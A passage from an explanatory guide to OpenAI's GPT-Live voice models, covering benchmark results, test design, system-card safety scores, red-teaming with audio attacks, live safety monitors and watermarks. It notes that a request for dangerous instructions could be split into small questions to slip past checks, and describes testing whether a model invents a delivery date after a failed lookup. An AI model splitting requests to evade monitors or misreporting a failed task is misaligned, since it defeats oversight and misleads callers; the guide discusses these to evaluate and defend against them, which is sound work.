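| Ultravox | 41% | 47.9% | 88.0% | 8.4 |

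Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest but failed to answer 22 of the 100 requests. It trailed GPT-Realtime by six points, or six recordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Every system had trouble when speakers corrected themselves. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of the tasks in which the speaker changed a detail, and the chain of models completed 18%. GPT-Live should do better because it keeps listening while it talks, but this comparison predates it.

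The filler phrases in the table are openers such as "let me check on that". Ultravox used one in 88% of tasks and usually spoke before it had started looking anything up. The phrase made it seem quick, but the answer still took more than eight seconds.

Two of these measures could make GPT-Live look worse than it is. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* counts any reply that starts before the user has finished as an interruption, and that can include a friendly "okay" during a pause. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that, like GPT-Live, separates conversation from tool use. Its interruption rate was high because it made listening sounds during pauses, and its filler rate was high because it was designed to say something before each lookup. Neither behavior is necessarily a fault, so it helps to listen to some of the recordings before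 trusting the totals.

### Where Google and other rivals stand

Newer models appear on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which combines several tests. Its conversation score comes from earlier versions of Full-Duplex-Bench. Its phone tasks come from *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark from the company Sierra in which a simulated customer calls and the model passes if the customer's records are correct at the end. For the preference rating, people complete the same task with two unnamed systems and choose the one they prefer. The scale is set so that GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 1,000.

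| System | Conversation | Phone tasks | Preference rating | Seconds to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 94.9% | 74.5% | 984 | 1.34 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 97.3% | 59.3% | 1,001 | 1.24 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | 95.7% | 45.7% | 954 | 1.21 |
| Google Gemini 4 Live | 94.5% | 75.0% | 949 | 0.39 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 30.1% | 1,063 | 1.18 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 97.0% | 71.6% | 1,062 | 0.81 |
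| Phonic 1.1 | No score | 82.8% | 1,051 | 0.80 |
| Alibaba Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 98.4% | 54.6% | 844 | 1.54 |

The two GPT-Live-1 rows show how much the backend matters. The same voice model completes 15 percentage points more of the phone tasks with Astra at medium effort than with Sol at low effort. People did not prefer the Astra version, though. The 17-point difference in rating is too small to mean much, since Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives margins of about 27 points either way for most systems.

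GPT-Live-1 with Astra and Gemini 4 Live are effectively tied on phone tasks, since their scores differ by half a percentage point, or less than one task in 150. Gemini 4 Live makes its first sound almost a second sooner. Phonic 1.1 is ahead of both, so OpenAI, which was first in September, is no longer first on this version of the test.

Gemini 3.8 Live fails 70% of the phone tasks, yet people like it more than almost anything else in the table. On the usual rating scale, they would choose it over GPT-Live-1 with Sol about 59% of the time. The tasks in the preference test are easier, such as ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45, and Gemini 3.8 Live completed 95% of those that needed a tool. The preference test may be the better guide for a shop that only reads out delivery dates, while the task scores are a better starting point for a phone company with complicated billing disputes.

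The phone tasks may put rival models at a disadvantage. GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions telling it to pass reasoning and lookups to its backend, and its simulated caller works slightly differently. This is a sensible way to run GPT-Live, but it makes small differences between companies' scores even less reliable.

Delegation doesn't help with every kind of question. On 1,000 spoken logic and counting puzzles, GPT-Live-1 with Astra scores 90.1%, below the 95.8% of the older GPT-Realtime-2.1. This may be because the voice model tries some puzzles itself when it should hand them over.

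### What is known about GPT-Live-1.1

Artificial Analysis lists GPT-Live-1 but not GPT-Live-1.1, and no independent comparison of the two versions appears to have come out since October. Press coverage of the November release, such as *OpenAI开放GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026) from the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), repeats OpenAI's claims without giving figures.

Nobody appears to have measured how much less often the model says "checking..." either. The filler rate in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* would be a poor measure because OpenAI promised a wider range of phrases, not fewer, so a model could keep the same filler rate and still sound less repetitive. A tester would need to count how often the most common phrase comes up.

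The claim about letters and digits is easier to check. Artificial Analysis describes a test in which the model phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a code or an email address. The model makes the call once on an ordinary line, once with heavy noise and once with distorted speech, and passes only if it records the detail correctly all three times.

The model can hear a code correctly and still say it back wrongly. Parloa's *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* describes GPT-Live-1 doing this with a booking reference. If it happened with an order code, a shop's software would find the right order, but the caller would think it had found the wrong one. Testers should compare both the lookup and the spoken reply with the original code.

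### A before-and-after test with 50 calls

ChatGPT users can no longer choose GPT-Live-1, but developers can run the same calls on both versions through the API. The voice, prompt, backend model and reasoning effort should stay the same, because changing the backend alone could hide any difference between the voice models. The prompt should specify when the model looks something up but not what it says while it waits, or both versions may repeat the same scripted phrase.

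For the bicycle shop, every call could include one order lookup, with some complications added:

| Calls | What the caller does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Asks for a delivery date | Is the date right? |
| 10 | Pauses for two seconds in the middle of the order number | Does the model start answering? |
| 10 | Cuts in with a different order number | How soon does it stop, and which order does it report? |
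| 5 | Says "mm-hmm" during the answer | Does it carry on? |
| 5 | Has someone else talking nearby | Does it answer that person? |

Recorded caller lines keep the timing identical, and a person can play the next one when the model is ready. It's best to alternate between the two models so that a slow hour on the network affects both. At two minutes a call, the 100 calls would cost about $10, plus backend charges.

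The team should write down what counts as an interruption before listening to the recordings. A reasonable rule is to count one whenever the model says more than a listening sound before the caller has finished. For delays, the team can measure Agora's three timings on the recordings.

A test of preambles needs to count both how many each model uses and how many of those share the most common wording. Suppose each model uses 50 preambles, but GPT-Live-1 says "let me check" in 30 of them and GPT-Live-1.1 in 12. The new model would be less repetitive but would use just as many preambles.

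The blind comparison could use 15 people, each of whom hears ten pairs of recordings in random order and picks the call they would rather have had. Each of the 50 pairs then gets three votes, and the majority decides. If everyone is guessing, GPT-Live-1.1 will win 30 or more pairs about 10% of the time and 32 or more about 3% of the time, so 30 wins is weak evidence of improvement and 32 is fairly good evidence.

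The raters are only listening, though, and being talked over for half a second is probably more annoying to the person on the phone than to a listener. A few of the raters should make calls themselves, again without knowing which model they have.

Fifty calls are enough to detect a large change in preambles or preference, but they can easily miss a rare fault. Even if GPT-Live-1.1 doesn't interrupt in any of the ten calls where the caller pauses, it could still be interrupting as many as a quarter of callers who pause. A team that cares mainly about interruptions should make more calls with pauses and fewer plain ones.

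## Judging whether the model is safe to talk to

GPT-Live-1.1 may be slightly less safe than its predecessor in some respects. The Russian technology site 3DNews reported that OpenAI admitted the new models follow safety rules less well than their predecessors in some cases. Readers can check this against the GPT-Live-1.1 system card, which OpenAI lists on its Deployment Safety Hub.

"Some cases" could mean a one-point drop on gory stories or a ten-point drop on self-harm, so the card's readers need to know the category and size of each drop. They also need to know which older model OpenAI used for comparison. GPT-Live-1 is a tougher standard than Advanced Voice Mode because it did much better on most of the safety tests in July.

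OpenAI also reported two drops in July. Reading its card on GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini is good practice for reading the new card, but the July scores shouldn't be quoted for GPT-Live-1.1.

### How OpenAI tested the July models

OpenAI used two sets of prompts. The first came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. OpenAI took steps to remove personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the new model's replies and graded them for safety. It built each category around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had given less than ideal answers.

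For the second set, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and turned them into synthetic speech. This let it test situations that rarely come up in real recordings.

Both sets are hard on purpose, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18% of everyday conversations go wrong. OpenAI has to measure real traffic to find out how common a problem is. It published some early measurements of this kind for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm when it released the text model GPT-5.1, but the July voice card has none.

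The way OpenAI chose the real recordings also favours the new models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 10 of 1,000 prompts, mostly different ones. If a tester keeps only the 10 prompts that the old model failed, the new model will pass most of them and look far safer. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 in two categories, but it probably accounts for some of the improvement on real audio. A drop in score on the same prompts is harder to dismiss, because the selection favours the new models.

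It is also unclear how much the first test captured beyond the words. If the model received only the transcript, "I'm fine" said in tears would have looked the same as "I'm fine" said cheerfully. The model did receive the synthetic prompts as audio, but a generated voice may not sound distressed the way a person does.

### The July scores

In each pair below, the first score is for the older Advanced Voice Mode model and the second is for the GPT-Live model that replaced it. A perfect score is 1.00.

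| Category | Real audio, GPT-Live-1 | Real audio, mini | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
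| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The clearest gain is on illicit behaviour, such as requests for help with a crime. On real audio, GPT-Live-1 failed on about 3 in 100 hard prompts, compared with 26 in 100 for Advanced Voice Mode.

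Mental health is the weakest category on the synthetic prompts, even after a large improvement. OpenAI uses this category for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. GPT-Live-1 failed about one in six of the category's synthetic prompts, and mini failed nearly one in five.

In July, free users had the weaker model, mini, and the difference matters most on self-harm. On real audio, mini failed 8% of hard prompts and GPT-Live-1 failed 4%. The October card is worth checking to see whether Quip has narrowed that gap.

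The results for emotional reliance differ from the rest. OpenAI defines it as unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, and grades whether the model's replies encourage it. GPT-Live-1 improved a lot on the synthetic prompts but scored lower on the real ones.

OpenAI's general explanation for such differences is that real conversations are more ambiguous, have a longer history and include people who keep pushing the model towards a bad answer. For example, someone in a synthetic prompt might say that ChatGPT is their only friend, which is easy to recognise. A real user might chat every evening and mention in passing that they have cancelled on a friend again. "I'm always here for you" is a kind reply to one such remark, but a poor one if the user is slowly giving up on other people.

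The scores include delegation, so they partly reflect the backend model of the time, GPT-5.5. Even GPT-Live-1 could score differently with a newer backend.

### Is the drop in emotional reliance real?

GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on real audio, and its predecessor scored 0.88. OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant, but it doesn't give the number of prompts or name the test it used.

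To see what this could mean, suppose OpenAI had tested each model on 100 separate prompts. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, would be:

Standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.05

Dividing the drop by the standard error gives the z-score:

z = 0.06 / 0.05 ≈ 1.2

The z-score is 1.2, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Two equally safe models would show a difference at least this large about 23% of the time.

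The models may still differ in safety. With 100 prompts each, the results are consistent with anything from a 16-point drop to a 4-point gain. A six-point gap would need roughly 270 prompts per model to reach 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance. A test of that size would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true six-point drop, and an 80% chance would require about 550 prompts per model.

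With only 100 prompts, the gain on illicit behaviour would be clearly statistically significant, with a z-score of 4.9. A test of this size can therefore confirm large improvements and still miss a moderate decline.

The calculation changes if both models answered the same prompts, as they may well have done here. It then depends only on the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If GPT-Live-1 failed six prompts that its predecessor passed, and passed none that its predecessor failed, the drop would be significant (p = 0.03). If it failed ten that its predecessor passed, and passed four that its predecessor failed, the scores would still be 0.88 and 0.82, but the drop would not be significant (p = 0.18).

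The safest conclusion is that GPT-Live-1 showed no improvement on emotional reliance in real conversations and may have got worse. Mini's score on sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95, a smaller drop that OpenAI doesn't consider significant either. Confirming a drop of that size would take more than 700 prompts per model.

Total harm also depends on how much people use the feature. OpenAI says voice use has almost doubled since July. If the number of difficult conversations also doubled, and the failure rate in them really rose from 12% to 18%, the number of bad replies would triple.

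### What the red teamers tried

OpenAI used internal and external red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before launch. They worked in several languages and tested the models without the safety systems that monitor live calls, so their attacks tested the models' own training.

The testers began before the models had any safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI added it. Some of their attacks relied on sound. They used childlike voices, asked the model to identify a speaker or guess sensitive traits from a voice, and distorted the audio. They also tested conversations involving scams, manipulation, self-harm and emotional reliance.

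Sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm emerged as priorities in the early rounds. Voice cloning and impersonation needed less work because the models already followed OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI says later rounds of red teaming confirmed that its fixes were robust, but this claim is hard to judge because it gives no number of attempts or success rate. For emotional reliance, the lower score on real audio is a reason for some doubt. Red teaming may also miss this kind of harm, because testers tend to try things that are obviously wrong, while the damage from a friendly conversation may build up over weeks.

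The card also doesn't break down its scores by language, so people who mix Hindi and English can't tell whether the model recognises distress as well in their everyday speech as in English.

### What happens when a call turns dangerous

While someone talks to ChatGPT, separate safety systems check both the user's words and the model's replies. If the systems detect something potentially unsafe, such as the user saying they want to hurt themselves, they can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call.

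OpenAI adapted the self-harm support it already offered in text chats, including crisis helplines that experts have vetted. Someone who is driving or lying in the dark may not see a helpline on the screen, so a spoken message is important.

Ending the call stops the model from making things worse, but it leaves a distressed person alone. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how serious a conversation has to be before the call ends. Someone who is in danger should contact a crisis line or emergency services directly, because a chatbot call can also end without warning for ordinary reasons, such as a weak connection.

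The checks run while the model is speaking, so the user may hear the start of a bad answer before the system stops it. At a normal pace of 150 words a minute, a two-second delay would let five words through. The first five words of a long explanation are probably harmless, but the model can agree with a delusion in that time.

The live checks can also raise false alarms. A crime writer who asks about poisons could be interrupted, which might not happen in a text chat because the writer would have typed out the context first. OpenAI published no rates for missed dangers or false alarms in July, so the safety scores can't be used to estimate how well the live checks work.

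Automated monitors may end the call if someone asks for help with biological or chemical weapons. Callers who keep trying may get a worse service. OpenAI can also take action against callers' accounts.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI says it trained GPT-Live to behave appropriately with teenagers. Parents can use Parental Controls to decide whether their child can use voice. OpenAI may notify a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's in higher-risk cases involving signs of self-harm or suicidal intent.

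The word "may" means a parent who gets no notification can't conclude that nothing is wrong. The controls also do little to protect a teenager who uses a friend's account or an unlinked one.

Common Sense Media, an independent US organisation that reviews technology for families, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. It rated the teen version an unacceptable risk for children, according to Москва 24's *CSM* (2026), a Russian news report from 7 October. The report came out a week before GPT-Live-1.1, so the rating can't cover the new voice model, but it is a good reason for parents not to rely on OpenAI's protections alone.

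A parent deciding whether to allow voice could start with how the teenager is likely to use it. Practising French for half an hour in the kitchen is easier to supervise than talking to ChatGPT in bed every night. Turning voice off doesn't remove the risks of text chat, though.

### Imitated voices and watermarks

In its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI already listed unauthorised voice generation and speaker identification among the main risks. The first could let someone clone a relative's voice, and the second could expose an anonymous speaker.

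ChatGPT offers only preset voices, so it is a poor tool for imitating a particular person, but many scams don't require that. A caller pretending to work for a bank only has to sound professional, as most of the preset voices do.

Since 31 July, OpenAI has put SynthID watermarks in supported audio from ChatGPT's voice feature and the API. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, adds a signal that people shouldn't notice but software can detect. Anyone can check an audio file with OpenAI's public verification tool, and organisations can build the check into their own software.

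A newspaper could use the tool to check a recording of a politician before publishing it. If the tool finds OpenAI's watermark, the newspaper has strong evidence that at least part of the audio is synthetic. If it finds no watermark, the audio could still be synthetic, since it could come from another company's model, an unsupported OpenAI product or the weeks before the watermark existed. Heavy editing or a poor phone line might also have damaged the watermark.

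The tool works on files, so it doesn't help someone on the phone with a suspected scammer. Hanging up and calling the bank or relative on a known number is safer than judging whether the voice sounds artificial.

### Weapons, hacking and self-improvement

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for the most severe risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Models rated High in one of these categories need stronger safeguards. For the July launch, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither voice model could plausibly reach High in any category when working without delegation.

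That condition leaves out much of what people use, since the voice model normally has a stronger model to delegate work to. OpenAI says delegated work gets the safeguards of the model that does it. This is reasonable as long as those safeguards work equally well on spoken requests, which can be vaguer and more spread out than typed ones. For example, a person could ask for dangerous instructions in ten small questions over half an hour.

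The case on cybersecurity is stronger, because voice models that can't run code have little opportunity to attack anything without the backend.

OpenAI didn't run its self-improvement tests on either voice model because both were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This makes sense if GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below the High level for self-improvement, since a model built for conversation is unlikely to be better at AI research than the model it relies on for help.

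None of the three categories covers emotional reliance or persuasion. OpenAI did rate persuasion in 2024, giving GPT-4o a "medium". The July decision is therefore reassuring about weapons and hacking, but it doesn't show whether a voice people enjoy talking to could influence their opinions or spending.

### Loneliness, dependence and Bubbie

OpenAI's emotional reliance tests grade what the model says. They can't show what happens to the person after a month of conversations.

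To find out whether chatbots make people lonelier, researchers need to assign people at random to different chatbots. Otherwise, if heavy users turn out to be lonelier, it could be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. In 2025, MIT and OpenAI ran a randomised study that compared how voice and text chatbots affected loneliness and dependence. The study predates GPT-Live, so its results may not apply to the new models.

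OpenAI's work on its text models shows that replies in this area can improve. For an October 2025 update, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. These figures also measure replies, and a model can give better replies without making its users less dependent on it.

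When GPT-Live launched, OpenAI said it was starting longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance. Results that separate light users from heavy ones would be the most useful, because an average could hide serious harm to a small group.

A warm voice like Bubbie, the grandmotherly one from October, might comfort a lonely person and make it easier for them to call a friend, or it might make calling a friend seem less necessary. The July scores can't show which happens, because they predate Bubbie and OpenAI didn't break them down by voice.

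Comparing people who chose Bubbie with people who chose Cove wouldn't settle it either, because lonelier people may prefer Bubbie. A better trial would assign the voice at random and follow people for at least a month. It would record how lonely they feel, how much time they spend with other people, how long they talk to ChatGPT and whether they have trouble cutting down. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), it would need nearly 400 people in each group.

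Even then, Bubbie and Cove differ in more than warmth. Developers can run a cleaner comparison through the API by giving one voice two sets of instructions, one affectionate and one neutral. The researchers would need to exclude people in crisis and have a plan for participants who get worse.

Until there are results for voices like this, someone who talks to Bubbie every day can watch for signs such as cancelling plans in order to talk or feeling upset when the daily allowance runs out. Switching to a plainer voice for two weeks is an easy experiment, though one person's experience isn't much evidence about anyone else's.

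### Safety tests for an application

The bicycle shop's phone line carries less emotional risk than a companion app for older people, but callers still need honest answers. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on two models that developers can use as the backend, has a section on not deceiving users. One heading in that section, "Broken Search Tool", suggests a test of whether the model admits that a search has failed.

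The shop can run its own version by disconnecting the order database and making 20 test calls. The model should tell the caller that it can't check the order, and it shouldn't invent a delivery date. If it passes all 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so this is a minimum check before launch. The test should cover the complete system, because even if the backend correctly reports "the lookup failed", the voice model might tell the caller "your parcel is on its way".

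A companion app needs longer tests, in which testers hold conversations of 20 minutes or more and return to the same subject over several days. Ten separate questions about loneliness won't show much about how the model responds to a user who calls every evening. A mental health professional should help write the scenarios and judge the recordings, since a warm tone can make a bad answer sound caring. The testers should be actors or staff with a script, not people in distress.

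The team should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the voice model, the backend or the instructions. A new backend may improve answers about medication without changing how the voice model responds when a caller says, "You're the only one I talk to."
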